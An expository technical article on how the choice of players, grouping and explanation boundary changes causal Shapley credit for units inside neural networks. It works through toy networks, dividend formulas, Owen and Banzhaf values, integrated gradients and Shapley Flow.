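# How the choice of units and boundary changes causal Shapley credit inside neural networks

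## What is known about a network's graph and what must still be chosen

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing what a group produces among its members. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in game theory in 1953, and machine-learning researchers later used it to explain predictions. They treat a model's inputs as the group and its prediction as the product, and the rule gives each input a number for its share. An analyst can also apply the rule to a neural network's internal parts and ask how much of an output each part is responsible for.

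Causal Shapley methods are variants that take account of a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. For ordinary data, this graph is mostly guesswork. For a trained network, it is known exactly, because it is the network's computational graph, in which an arrow runs from each quantity to whatever the network computes from it. But the exact graph doesn't determine the credit, because an analyst must still choose how finely to draw the network and how early or late in it to start the explanation. These choices change the credit even though the network's computation stays the same.

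### The Shapley value

A Shapley calculation starts from a set of players (the units that receive credit) and a value function v. For each subset S of the players, called a coalition, v(S) is the model's output, or its score on some task, when exactly the players in S are on. The network still needs a value for each player that is off, so that player is set to a reference value, which can be zero, its mean over many inputs, or its value on another input.

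Now switch the players on one at a time and note how much v changes when player i joins. The Shapley value of i is that change, averaged over all the orders in which the players could join:

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\big[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^{\pi})\big]=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

Here N is the set of all n players, π is one order of the players, and P is the set of players ahead of i in that order. The second form just groups the orders that put the same players ahead of i.

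*The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson et al., 2022) works through a game of three players. Players 1, 2 and 3 are worth 7, 11 and 14 alone. Players 1 and 2 together are worth 18, players 1 and 3 21, players 2 and 3 23, and all three 25. Player 1 adds 7 in the four orders where it joins first or second and 2 in the two orders where it joins last, so its Shapley value, the average over all six orders, is 32/6, or about 5.3. Players 2 and 3 get about 8.3 and 11.3, and the three values sum to 25. With n players there are 2ⁿ coalitions to evaluate, so for large n analysts usually average over a random sample of orders.

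The rule owes its standing to four axioms:

- Efficiency: the credits add up to v(N) − v(∅), the whole difference between everything on and everything off.
- Null player: a player that never changes v gets zero.
- Symmetry: two players that make the same difference to every coalition get the same credit.
- Linearity: if v is a weighted sum of two value functions, the credits are the same weighted sum.

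Shapley proved that only one rule satisfies all four. But the proof starts from a given N and v, and doesn't show how to choose them.

A logical OR unit outputs 1 if at least one of its two inputs is on. When both are on, v(∅) = 0 and every other coalition is worth 1. Whichever input joins first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 1/2. But removing either input alone leaves the output at 1, so a test that removed only one component at a time would score both as useless.

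Real models show roughly this kind of redundancy. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated layers of a language model with 7 billion parameters by overwriting a layer's output and letting everything downstream recompute. When they ablated one attention layer, a later one often increased its contribution. In the middle of the network, this and other downstream adjustments made up for about 70% of the loss.

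In the OR example, each input's credit of one half also depends on the reference value. If "off" means "set to 1", every coalition, including the empty one, is worth 1, so both inputs get zero credit.

### Dividends

There is a second way to write the Shapley value that makes many of the later puzzles easier to see. The dividend d(T) of a set of players T is the part of v that T produces jointly and that no smaller subset of it produces. One computes it from the bottom up, by taking v(T) and subtracting the dividends of all the smaller sets inside T:

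$$d(T)=v(T)-\sum_{R\subsetneq T}d(R),\qquad \phi_i=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{d(T)}{|T|}$$

*Beyond Shapley Values* (2025), following John Harsanyi's 1963 work, explains that the Shapley value divides each dividend equally among the members of its set. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023) applies the same identity to neural networks.

In the OR example, each input has a dividend of 1, and the pair has a dividend of −1 because the two together produce one less than the sum of their separate contributions. Each input is credited with its own dividend plus half of the pair's, which is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. For a logical AND, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are on, each input has a dividend of 0 and the pair has a dividend of 1, so each input is again credited with 1/2. The credits therefore don't show whether the inputs are interchangeable or both necessary.

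Equal sharing among the members of a set T divides by |T|, the number of members the analyst has counted, so merging or splitting some players can change the credit of players that were not merged or split.

### Bringing in a causal graph

*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) uses bicycle rentals as its running example. A simplified version with made-up numbers shows how the main variants differ. A model receives the season and the temperature but uses only the temperature, adding 100 rentals for each degree above the yearly average. Today is 5 degrees above that average, so the model predicts 500 rentals above normal. But days in this season are usually 8 degrees above the yearly average.

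Marginal Shapley values don't account for the link between season and temperature. The value of a coalition is the average prediction when the "on" features have today's values and the "off" features are drawn from the data without regard to the "on" ones. The season gets nothing and the temperature gets all 500. Building on work by Dominik Janzing and colleagues, Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, defends this as a causal calculation about the model itself. Averaging in this way is equivalent to a do-intervention on the model's inputs, which forces a variable to a value and cuts any arrows that normally determine it. The drawback is that the model is evaluated on impossible cases, such as a fifteen-year-old with a driving licence. Conditional Shapley values avoid those cases by drawing the "off" features only from cases that match the "on" ones, but they can give credit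 to a feature the model doesn't use merely because it correlates with one the model does use, which Rozenfeld regards as a fatal flaw.

*Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) drops the symmetry axiom and averages only over a chosen set of orders, normally those in which known causes come before their effects. An analyst who prefers immediate causes to root causes can reverse this. With the season first, the season gets 800, the rentals predicted from it alone, and the temperature gets −300 because the day is cool for the time of year. In the paper's experiment, a neural network predicted from census data whether a person earns over $50,000. Sex had a relatively small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours, which come after it in the order.

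The causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues change the value function and can keep all the orders. They define

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\big]$$

so forcing a feature to its value also shifts everything downstream of it. Forcing the season raises the expected temperature by 8 degrees, while forcing the temperature does nothing to the season. If some third factor drove both features, forcing the season would leave the temperature alone, and the season would get zero. Conditional averaging gives the same answer in both situations.

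| Method | Season | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | +500 |
| Causal, all orders | +400 | +100 |
| Asymmetric, season first | +800 | −300 |

All three rows add up to 500. Heskes and colleagues think the choice between the last two may depend on context, but they point to a weakness of restricted orders. In a model that computes XOR (1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1) on random, independent inputs, each input gets 1/4 when the output is 1. If we specify that input 1 precedes input 2, even with a causal link of zero strength, the asymmetric credits become 0 and 1/2, so half of the total credit moves from input 1 to input 2.

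A causal graph also doesn't guarantee a sensible answer. In *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) imagine a bank that checks credit scores only for men and rejects everyone else. When the bank rejects a woman with bad credit, common Shapley tools split the blame about evenly between her gender and her credit score, which the bank never checked. Urbaniak and colleagues report that causal Shapley values also conflict with the causal structure in some cases.

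### Assumed graphs and known graphs

For tabular data, everything in the previous section depends on causal arrows that someone has to supply. The software documented in *shapr* (2025) requires the user to provide at least a partial causal ordering of the features and, for causal Shapley values, to judge whether features of equal rank share a hidden common cause. Frye and colleagues call it exceedingly rare in machine learning to know the full causal model behind a dataset. Heskes and colleagues note that even a complete graph may not be enough, because observational data can't always show what an intervention would do.

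Almost none of these difficulties arise inside a network. McGrath and colleagues treat the computational graph as the causal graph. The input serves as the outside conditions, and each activation (a number or vector that the network computes along the way) follows from its parents by a formula that anyone with the weights can read. A do-intervention means overwriting an activation and running the rest of the network. There are no hidden common causes, and one can run the network to see what would have happened instead of estimating it. They write that analysts "know the causal model with complete certainty", but in the same passage they say that the correct unit of analysis remains unclear.

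One difficulty from tabular data does carry over to networks. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe a dataset whose third feature is the product of the first two. Setting the three independently produces cases that could never occur, and the model's response to them may reveal little about its normal operation. Every hidden unit in a network is likewise a fixed function of what comes before it, so a coalition that keeps a unit on and turns its parents off can put the network in a state that no input would produce. The analyst can measure the output in that state exactly, but must still decide whether it should count towards an explanation of ordinary behavior.

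### One forward pass, many graphs

Many of the networks in this literature are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. Each layer contains several attention heads and an MLP, a small network that works on one position at a time. Each head and MLP reads the stream and adds its output back in.

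Attention heads are the components that move information between positions. A head compares a query from the receiving position with keys from that position and earlier positions. The strength of each match determines how much of the corresponding value the head moves to the receiving position.

Because the stream is a sum, each component's output is directly available to every later component. This lets *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) and much related work draw the model as a graph whose nodes are components. An edge carries one component's output to one later component, and a path is a chain of edges from input to output. A circuit is a small part of this graph responsible for some behavior.

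The number of edges in a network's graph depends on how the graph is drawn, even for a single model. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Under the standard rule in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), with one input node and one output node, its graph has 11,611 edges. Counting the messages into each head's queries, keys and values separately gives 32,491. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) also gives every component a separate node at every token position, which raises the average to about 593,000 edges on one set of prompts. For the larger Llama-3-8B, the average on the same set is 25.7 million. The GPT-2 small graphs all return the same output for the same input, so in that sense none is more faithful to the computation than the others.

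The analyst must also choose the nodes. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) lists possible nodes such as whole layers, attention blocks, MLPs, attention heads, single neurons, groups of neurons, and directions that don't line up with any neuron. Several components can also be grouped into one node. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) works with blocks, heads and neurons at once.

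Directions are the least intuitive of these. Suppose two neurons have activations 3 and 1, and the output is their sum, 4. With zero as the reference value, the neurons get credits of 3 and 1. We can also describe the same activations by their average, 2, and half their difference, 1. The output is twice the average, so the average now gets a credit of 4 and the difference gets 0. Neither description loses information, since each can be calculated from the other. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) warns that studying single neurons won't be illuminating if a network stores its information in directions. That may be a good reason to prefer one description, but it depends on what the network represents, which we can't learn from the wiring alone.

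### The remaining choices

Even an analyst with perfect knowledge of a network must choose which units to treat as players, how finely to divide them, where the explained part of the graph begins and ends, and what it means for a player to be present or absent.

Choosing edges as the players, for instance, allows credit to differ between two messages from the same component. It doesn't make the players independent. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, consider two edges that enter the same component, and replace the message on each with the one from a corrupted prompt. For small changes Δm₁ and Δm₂, the extra effect of making both replacements at once is approximately

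$$\Delta m_1^{\top}\,Q\,\Delta m_2$$

where Q is the matrix of second derivatives of the task score with respect to the component's input. This is the pair's dividend, if one counts a replacement as switching a player in. It vanishes when everything downstream is linear, and otherwise the two edges have something joint to share.

Shapley credit depends on the grain, or how finely the network is divided into units. Kumar and colleagues show this with a general argument about duplicated features, which the OR example illustrates. Adding an exact copy of the second input as a third player changes the credits from 1/2 each to 1/3 each. The first input loses a third of its credit only because the second is now counted twice.

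The other two decisions show up even in a three-node chain, where an input x is copied to a hidden unit h and h is copied to the output. Here x is 1 and its reference value is 0. In Shapley Flow, a method that credits edges, an explanation boundary is a cut through the graph. Everything downstream of the cut counts as the model, and credit goes to what crosses the cut. All the credit therefore goes to x if the boundary is right after x, and to h if it is right after h.

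If x and h are both players, their credit can depend on the rule for switching players on and off. Under ablation, a player that is off stays at 0 and a player that is on computes its value from its parents. Neither x nor h can then produce an output alone, so the chain behaves like an AND. Under the rule of Heskes and colleagues, a player that is on stays at its actual value, 1, and a player that is off is recomputed. Either player can then produce the output alone, so the chain behaves like an OR. Averaging over both orders gives x and h credit of 1/2 each under either rule, which hides the difference. If only the causal order, x before h, is allowed, ablation gives all the credit to h and the other rule gives it all to x.

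McGrath and colleagues measured two effects of ablating a layer in their language model. The total effect includes the responses of later layers, whereas the direct effect holds those layers at their usual values. Ablating early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect, so how important an early layer looks depends on which effect the analyst uses to define v.

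## A four-unit network scored five ways, and what merging players does

In the three-node chain, x and h got 1/2 each under both switching rules, so the credits gave no sign that the rules differ. One more input and one more hidden unit are enough to pull them apart. The following network is a made-up example, and its scores are calculations made here from the definitions:

$$h_1=\mathrm{OR}(x_1,x_2),\qquad h_2=x_2,\qquad y=\mathrm{AND}(h_1,h_2)$$

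Every unit is 0 at the reference. On the explained input, x1, x2, h1, h2 and y are all 1, so the total credit to divide is 1.

The output always equals x2. When x2 is on, both hidden units are on regardless of x1. When x2 is off, h2 is off too, so the AND outputs 0. So x1 makes no difference to the output on any of the four possible inputs.

### Four scorings of one computation

| Players and switching rule | x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 |
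|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs only | 0 | 1 | – | – |
| Hidden layer only | – | – | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| All four, absent units set to 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| All four, present units forced to 1 | 1/12 | 7/12 | 1/12 | 1/4 |

A fifth scoring, by Shapley Flow, depends on where the analyst puts the explanation boundary.

When only the inputs are players, turning on x2 always changes the output from 0 to 1, and turning on x1 never changes it. So x2 gets all the credit and x1, a null player, gets none. The hidden units still compute, but they are part of the function that turns inputs into output.

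With only the hidden units as players, the function to explain is the final AND. It needs both h1 and h2 to be on, so each gets 1/2. h1 gets credit because the output is 0 in the coalition where h2 is on and h1 is off. No input can produce that state, since x2 turns on both hidden units or neither, so the output equals h2 on every real input. Without that coalition, there would be no evidence that the AND uses h1.

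If all four units are players and we ablate the absent ones, the output is 1 only when x2, h1 and h2 are all present. The input x1 isn't needed because x2 already turns on h1. The game's only nonzero dividend is 1, for the set {x2, h1, h2}, so each member of that set gets 1/3.

The last row uses the rule of Heskes and colleagues, which forces present units on and recomputes the rest, with absent inputs at 0. There are now three ways to turn the output on: force x2, force h2 and h1 together, or force h2 and x1 together. The four players can join in 24 orders, and in each order exactly one of them turns the output on:

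- x1 does so only if h2 has joined and nobody else has. Two orders begin with h2 and then x1, so x1 gets 2/24 = 1/12.
- h1 does so in the two orders that begin with h2 and then h1, and also gets 1/12.
- h2 does so if x2 has not yet joined but x1 or h1 has, which happens in six orders, so it gets 1/4.
- x2 does so in the remaining 14 orders and gets 7/12.

So the 1/12 for x1 comes entirely from the coalition {h2}, where the analyst holds h2 at 1 while x2 is at 0, although h2 is a copy of x2. In this artificial state the AND needs only h1, which x1 can supply. The null-player axiom still holds, because x1 changes v for this coalition and so isn't a null player. The 1/12 is a fair measure of what x1 could do if somebody interfered with h2, but it is misleading as a measure of x1's influence on the output when the network runs normally, which is zero.

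An analyst could try to remove such states by allowing only orders in which causes join before their effects, as in the asymmetric method of Frye and colleagues. This works with forced units. Because x2 always joins before h2, x2 gets all the credit, which matches the inputs-only scoring. With ablated units, however, the credit goes to whichever required unit joins last. Five orders respect the arrows, and if they count equally, h1 gets 3/5 and h2 gets 2/5. If the analyst drops x1 from the list of players, two orders remain and the hidden units get 1/2 each. Including x1 therefore moves a tenth of the credit from h2 to h1, even though x1 has no effect on the output, because the arrow from x1 to h1 tends to push h1 later in the order.

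### What happens when two players merge

The last two rows of the table also divide credit differently between the layers. Under ablation, the inputs' credits sum to 1/3 and the hidden units' to 2/3, and under forcing these totals are swapped. If the analyst instead treats each layer as a single player from the start, each layer gets 1/2 in both cases, because the output needs both layers under ablation (an AND) and either layer is enough under forcing (an OR). Merging the units into layers therefore removes the disagreement in this example, but it also changes every total.

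The dividend formula shows exactly when this happens. The derivation here uses nothing else. Merge players i and j into one player that switches both on or off together, and consider a set T with dividend d(T). If T contains at most one of the two, it has as many members as before and nobody's share changes. If T contains both, its size falls from |T| to |T| − 1. Before the merger, i and j received two shares of d(T)/|T|. Afterwards the merged player receives one share of d(T)/(|T| − 1). Summed over all such sets, the change in the pair's total is

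$$\Delta_{ij}=\sum_{T\ni i,j}d(T)\left[\frac{1}{|T|-1}-\frac{2}{|T|}\right]=-\sum_{T\ni i,j}\frac{|T|-2}{|T|\,(|T|-1)}\,d(T)$$

The derivation relies on a simple fact about dividends after a merger, which He, Shan and Zhou (2025), in *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value*, use in its general form. The dividend of a set of groups is the sum of the dividends of all player sets that have at least one member in each of those groups and none outside them. (Their printed condition omits the words "and none outside them", but the formula needs them.)

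When T is just {i, j}, the factor |T| − 2 is zero, so merging two players doesn't change the credit they get for what they produce between themselves. Their total changes only through what they produce jointly with outsiders. Merging shifts 1/6 of the dividend for a set of three or four players, 3/20 for a set of five, and a slowly shrinking fraction for larger sets. Each outsider in T gains d(T)/(|T|(|T| − 1)) from the pair, or loses that much to the pair if the dividend is negative.

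Grouping players can move credit from one group to another only if v contains interactions among three or more players. The formula of Tan and colleagues for two edges entering the same component is a second-order approximation, so it leaves such interactions out. Where an approximation of this kind is accurate for the whole of v, the choice of grain doesn't matter for group totals.

On the four-unit network under ablation, the only nonzero dividend is 1, for {x2, h1, h2}. Merging the hidden units lowers their total from 2/3 to 1/2, as expected. A merger can also change the other players' credit without changing the merged pair's total. Under forcing, merging the two inputs leaves their total at 2/3, but h1 rises from 1/12 to 1/6 and h2 falls from 1/4 to 1/6. The inputs' total stays the same because two sets with nonzero dividends contain both inputs, {x1, x2, h2} with −1 and the set of all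 four units with +1, and their effects on that total cancel.

### AND, OR and majority

Suppose three units a, b and c all have the same role, and we merge a and b. Before the merge, each unit gets 1/3 of the credit by symmetry, whatever the function.

For an AND of all three units, the only dividend is 1, for the full set. Under the rule, the merged pair loses 1/6, so c's credit rises from 1/3 to 1/2. For an OR, each single unit has a dividend of 1, each pair has −1, and the full set has +1, as in the AND, so c's credit again rises to 1/2.

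A majority unit, which is on when at least two of the three inputs are on, behaves differently. Each pair has a dividend of 1. The pairs' dividends sum to 3 but the full set is worth only 1, so the full set's dividend is −2. Merging a and b raises their combined credit by 1/3 and lowers c's from 1/3 to 0. Since a and b now always act together, they form a majority by themselves, and c cannot change the output. The network still computes the same majority, but the analysis no longer includes cases where a and b differ.

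Economists call this effect collusion. In *Collusion, Exclusion, and Inclusion in Random-Order Bargaining*, Segal (2003) found that a pair gains from colluding when other players reduce the pair's complementarity, and loses when they increase it. Complementarity is the value two players add together minus the sum of what each adds alone. In the majority game, a and b have a complementarity of +1 when c is off, because neither adds anything without the other. When c is on, either one is enough, so their complementarity falls to −1 and the pair gains from colluding. The pair loses in the AND and the OR, where turning c on raises the complementarity from 0 to 1 and from −1 to 0, respectively.

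An earlier abstract of Segal's paper describes collusion as an agreement under which one player always brings the other along. This gives a second way to check the numbers. Let a bring b. In orders where b would have joined first, b now waits for a, and in orders where b would have joined later, b comes forward. For c, this matters only in the two orders where c used to stand between them:

| Order before | Order after | AND | OR | Majority |
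|---|---|---|---|---|
| b, c, a | c, then a and b | no change | c gains 1/6 | c loses 1/6 |
| a, c, b | a and b, then c | c gains 1/6 | no change | c loses 1/6 |

The AND and the OR give c the same increase for opposite reasons. Its credit rises in the AND because b no longer arrives last to complete the set, and in the OR because b no longer arrives first.

Merging players can change a unit's credit a lot. In an AND of 100 units, each gets 1/100. If 99 of them are the neurons of one layer and the analyst treats that layer as a single player, the remaining unit's credit rises to 1/2. The same is true for an OR of 100 units. It is therefore risky to compare the credit of "a layer" with that of "a head" without knowing how the analyst divided up everything else.

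### Splitting a unit

Splitting is the reverse of merging. An engineer can replace a hidden neuron with two copies, each with half the original's outgoing weight, without changing the network's output on any input.

Suppose the output is ReLU(a + b + c − 2), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. If each unit is 0 or 1, this is an AND of three units. Suppose we then split c into two additive halves that each contribute 1/2. With a and b on, each half adds 1/2 to the output whether or not the other is on, so the halves don't interact. Each set made up of a, b and one of the halves has a dividend of 1/2. No set with a nonzero dividend contains both halves, so the merging rule gives a change of zero. The halves get 1/6 each, and a and b keep their 1/3 each.

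This result depends on where the threshold lies, however. The function ReLU(2(a + b + c) − 5) has the same on-off table for a, b and c, with an output of 1 when all three are on and 0 otherwise. But when c is split into halves, the output is still 0 if a, b and only one half are on. The game becomes an AND of four players who each get 1/4, so the total for c rises from 1/3 to 1/2. If either half had been enough when a and b were on, the total for c would have fallen to 1/6.

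So an analyst who has measured all eight coalitions of a, b and c still can't tell how splitting c will affect the Shapley credit. Finding out requires experiments that switch parts of c separately.

### Choosing groups before or after the calculation

Most people who group players do it for practical reasons. In *groupShapley*, Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) propose calculating Shapley values directly for groups of input features. With 50 features in 5 groups, this cuts the number of terms by a factor of more than 10¹³. A categorical feature such as a person's job often enters a model as several 0/1 columns, and grouping gives them one score instead of a meaningless score for each.

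The alternative is to calculate a value for each feature and add up the values within each group. In the AND example, direct grouping gives {a, b} a credit of 1/2, and adding up gives 2/3. Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer the sums, which take longer to compute and are not proper Shapley values for the groups. They are right about the game played between groups, but the sums come from proper Shapley values for the game played between features, and the axioms don't determine which game to use. They themselves write that there is "no gold standard" for grouping features and suggest trying several groupings.

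They prove that the two calculations agree if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group, and the groups are statistically independent. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and the merging rule explains some of the cases where the calculations agree without them. In one simulation, they added products of two features from different groups to a linear model of ten features, which violates the first condition. When the features were independent, the products didn't widen the gap between the two calculations, as expected for interactions that involve only pairs. The gap grew when the features were correlated, because knowing one feature then changes the expected values of the others.

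In another of their simulations, with non-linear interactions between pairs of features in different groups, they report a large gap even when the features are independent. These interactions also involve only two features at a time, so an exact calculation should give no gap. The discrepancy remains unexplained. Sampling error is one possible cause, since their averages come from 1,000 random samples, but their similar model with interactions inside the groups shows no such gap under independence.

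*Shapley Sets* (Sivill and Flach, 2023) searches for variables that interact and groups them into one player, so that no interactions remain between players. For the function X1 + 2·X2·X3, with every feature going from 0 to 1, ordinary Shapley values give each feature 1. Shapley Sets gives 1 to X1 and 2 to the pair {X2, X3}, on the grounds that switching X2 or X3 alone back to 0 changes the output twice as much as switching X1 back.

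Groups built this way avoid the merging problem because no group shares a joint effect with units outside it. But the method loses detail about individual units. In the AND, OR and majority examples, all three units end up in one group with a credit of 1, and the four-unit network under forcing also becomes a single player. In a deep network, where most units feed into shared non-linear steps, an exact version of this method could easily return the whole network as one group.

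### The Owen value

Guillermo Owen proposed another response in 1977, for games whose players belong to unions. The analyst fixes a grouping and keeps the individual players. Each dividend is first split equally among the groups that have a member in T, and each group's part is then split equally among its members in T. In the formula that He and colleagues give,

$$\mathrm{Ow}_i=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{d(T)}{m_T\,|T\cap B(i)|}$$

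B(i) is the group that contains i, and m_T is the number of groups with a member in T. Equivalently, we can average over only the orders in which the members of each group join consecutively.

The Owen values in each group always add up to that group's Shapley value in the coarse game between groups. The two levels are therefore always consistent, which solves the problem with the layer totals. With the groups {a, b} and {c}, the Owen values of a, b and c are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 for both the AND and the OR, and 1/2, 1/2 and 0 for the majority unit.

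But the consistency comes from letting the chosen grouping determine the credit. In the majority example, c gets 0 if a and b form a group, 1/2 if c shares a group with either of them, and 1/3 if nobody is grouped. The function treats all three units alike, so it provides no basis for choosing a grouping.

In a network there may at least be natural groups, such as layers. When the four-unit network is grouped by layer, the Owen values are 0 for x1, 1/2 for x2 and 1/4 for each hidden unit, under both ablation and forcing. The 1/12 that x1 seemed not to deserve is gone, because the Owen value excludes any order that begins with h2 and then x1, since it would interrupt the hidden layer. The agreement between ablation and forcing depends on the grouping, though. If the analyst groups x2 with its copy h2 and leaves x1 and h1 alone, the group gets all the credit under forcing but only half under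 ablation, where h1 gets the other half.

Game theorists have also objected to the equal treatment of groups. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga (2008), in *The axiomatic approach to three values in games with coalition structure*, discuss the Harsanyi paradox, in which players who join forces in an AND game get less than they would have got separately. The paper compares the Owen value with two alternatives that give larger groups more weight. Weighting by size removes the paradox in the AND game, where {a, b} gets 2/3 and c keeps its 1/3.

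The same weights do not repair the other examples. In the OR, the merged pair and c each have a dividend of 1, and their joint dividend is −1. The pair bears two thirds of that deduction, leaving it with 1/3 and c with 2/3, which is further from the original credits than the result without weights. In the majority game, c is a null player after the merger and stays at 0. Size is also an unreliable basis for weights in a network, because an engineer can double a unit's size by splitting its neurons.

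### The Banzhaf value

The Banzhaf value gives every coalition of the other players equal weight:

$$\mathrm{Ba}_i=\frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{d(T)}{2^{|T|-1}}$$

This value is attractive here because merging i and j leaves their combined credit unchanged, as the second form shows. A set T that contains both loses one member, so its share per player doubles, and the merged player receives one doubled share in place of the pair's two original shares.

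Lehrer (1988), in *An axiomatization of the Banzhaf value*, derived the value from three axioms common to a wider family of rules and one about reducing a game. Casajus (2010), in *Amalgamating players, symmetry, and the Banzhaf value*, later showed that two requirements are enough to single it out. A merged pair must receive the sum of its members' separate values, and a player that adds the same amount to every coalition it joins must receive that amount.

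In the three-unit AND, each unit changes the output in one of the four coalitions of the others, so each gets 1/4. The credits add up to 3/4, although the output is 1. By Casajus's theorem, then, no rule can keep a pair's sum, treat players with a constant contribution as required, and also make the credits add up to the output in every game (efficiency).

Under the Banzhaf value, merging two players preserves their combined credit but can still change the credit of other players. Merging a and b in the AND keeps their total at 1/2, but c doubles from 1/4 to 1/2. The OR gives the same numbers. In the majority game, each unit starts with 1/2, for a total of 3/2. After the merge, the pair still has 1, but c drops to 0.

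Merged players are guaranteed to keep their combined credit only in a single merger of two players. Merging all three units of the AND gives one player with a credit of 1, whereas the separate units had a total of 3/4. The total changes because merging the other two units changes c's credit before c joins them.

Combining the Banzhaf value with fixed groups doesn't automatically restore consistency between levels. *Necessary players and values* (2024) notes that under the Banzhaf-Owen value, the total credit of a group's members need not match the credit the group receives in the coarse game. The two do match in a variant that uses the Banzhaf value between groups and the Shapley value within them. That variant is still sensitive to the choice of groups, because the coarse game is.

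### Integrated gradients

All the rules so far switch players fully on or fully off. Integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced in 2017, instead moves all the players gradually and at the same rate from their reference values to their actual values. At every point it measures how sensitive the output is to each player. For a function f, a reference r and actual values z,

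$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(z_i-r_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i}\big(r+t(z-r)\big)\,dt$$

The credits add up to f(z) − f(r). The players can be a network's inputs or the units of one hidden layer. If they are hidden units, f is everything downstream of that layer.

Grouping a and b means using a single parameter to move both from their reference values to their actual ones. By the chain rule, the output's sensitivity to this parameter is the sum of its sensitivities to a and b, each multiplied by that unit's total change. The path through the layer is the same as before, so the group's credit is exactly IG for a plus IG for b, and c's credit doesn't change.

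One can build all three examples from the sum s = a + b + c. The AND is ReLU(s − 2), the OR is min(1, s), and the majority is s − 1 cut off below 0 and above 1. Each unit gets 1/3 in all three. The table shows what c gets under each rule before and after a and b merge:

| Rule | AND | OR | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley (also Owen with a and b grouped) | 1/3 → 1/2 | 1/3 → 1/2 | 1/3 → 0 |
| Shapley with size weights | 1/3 → 1/3 | 1/3 → 2/3 | 1/3 → 0 |
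| Banzhaf | 1/4 → 1/2 | 1/4 → 1/2 | 1/2 → 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1/3 → 1/3 | 1/3 → 1/3 | 1/3 → 1/3 |

The rows are closely related. We can interpolate between the corners of the on-off game by summing, over every set T, d(T) times the product of its members' values. When every player has value t, the derivative with respect to player i is the sum of d(T)·t^(|T|−1) over the sets that contain i. Averaging this derivative over t from 0 to 1 turns each term into d(T)/|T|, and the sum of these terms is the Shapley value. At t = 1/2, the derivative is the Banzhaf value. The Shapley value is therefore integrated gradients applied to this interpolation. For the three-unit AND, the interpolation is the product abc. Merging a and b in the Shapley calculation replaces it with a product of two players, whereas integrated gradients keeps the original function and moves a and b together.

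The drawback of this stability is that the credit now depends on the network's output when units are between off and on. If f is the product of h1 and the square of h2, its on-off table is that of an AND, and Shapley gives 1/2 to each unit. Integrated gradients gives 1/3 to h1 and 2/3 to h2. This may be desirable if the units take intermediate values on ordinary inputs, but if they act as switches, much of the credit comes from states that never occur.

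The four-unit network has the same problem at its inputs. If the OR is implemented as min(1, x1 + x2) and the AND as ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1), we can move both inputs together from 0 to 1, with t as their shared value. Between t = 1/3 and t = 1/2, h1 is only partly on and the output is already above zero, so increasing x1 raises the output. The credits are 1/6 for x1 and 5/6 for x2. Although x1 makes no difference in any on-off case, its credit is twice what it was when the analyst forced hidden units into impossible states.

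The guarantee for group totals also applies only to units within one layer. At the hidden layer, the straight path gives h1 and h2 a credit of 1/2 each. But the network cannot follow a straight path through both layers at once, because when both inputs are at 1/2, h1 is already at 1, while a straight line would put it at 1/2. Conductance handles this by crediting hidden units along the path they actually take as the inputs change. Even within one layer, the guarantee covers only different groupings of the same units, so it does not extend to describing the layer along rotated axes, which changes the units themselves.

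## A causal graph cut at different places: Shapley Flow and the explanation boundary

Shapley Flow assigns credit to the arrows between units instead of to the units themselves, so one calculation covers every explanation boundary in a graph. Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2021) developed the method for models of tabular data, where the arrows represent causal relationships among the input features. An analyst can also apply it to the arrows inside a network, but the credits then depend on how the analyst draws them.

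### Cutting the sprinkler graph

Wang and colleagues start from an example in Judea Pearl's textbook *Causality*. A model predicts how likely a pavement is to be slippery from four features: the season, whether it is raining, whether a sprinkler is on, and whether the pavement is wet. The season affects the rain and the sprinkler, which both wet the pavement. For simplicity, the model uses only the sprinkler and the wetness directly.

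Suppose rain adds 3 to the wetness and the sprinkler adds 5, and the slipperiness score is the wetness plus 2 if the sprinkler is on. In the rainy season it rains and the sprinkler is off, so the score is 3. In the dry season it doesn't rain and the sprinkler is on, so the score is 7. If we explain the dry season with the rainy one as the reference, we have 4 points of credit to divide.

| Where the cut lies | Credit on the arrows that cross it |
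|---|---|
| Right after the season | season→rain −3, season→sprinkler +7 |
| After the rain and the sprinkler | rain→pavement −3, sprinkler→pavement +5, sprinkler→model +2 |
| Right before the model | pavement→model +2, sprinkler→model +2 |

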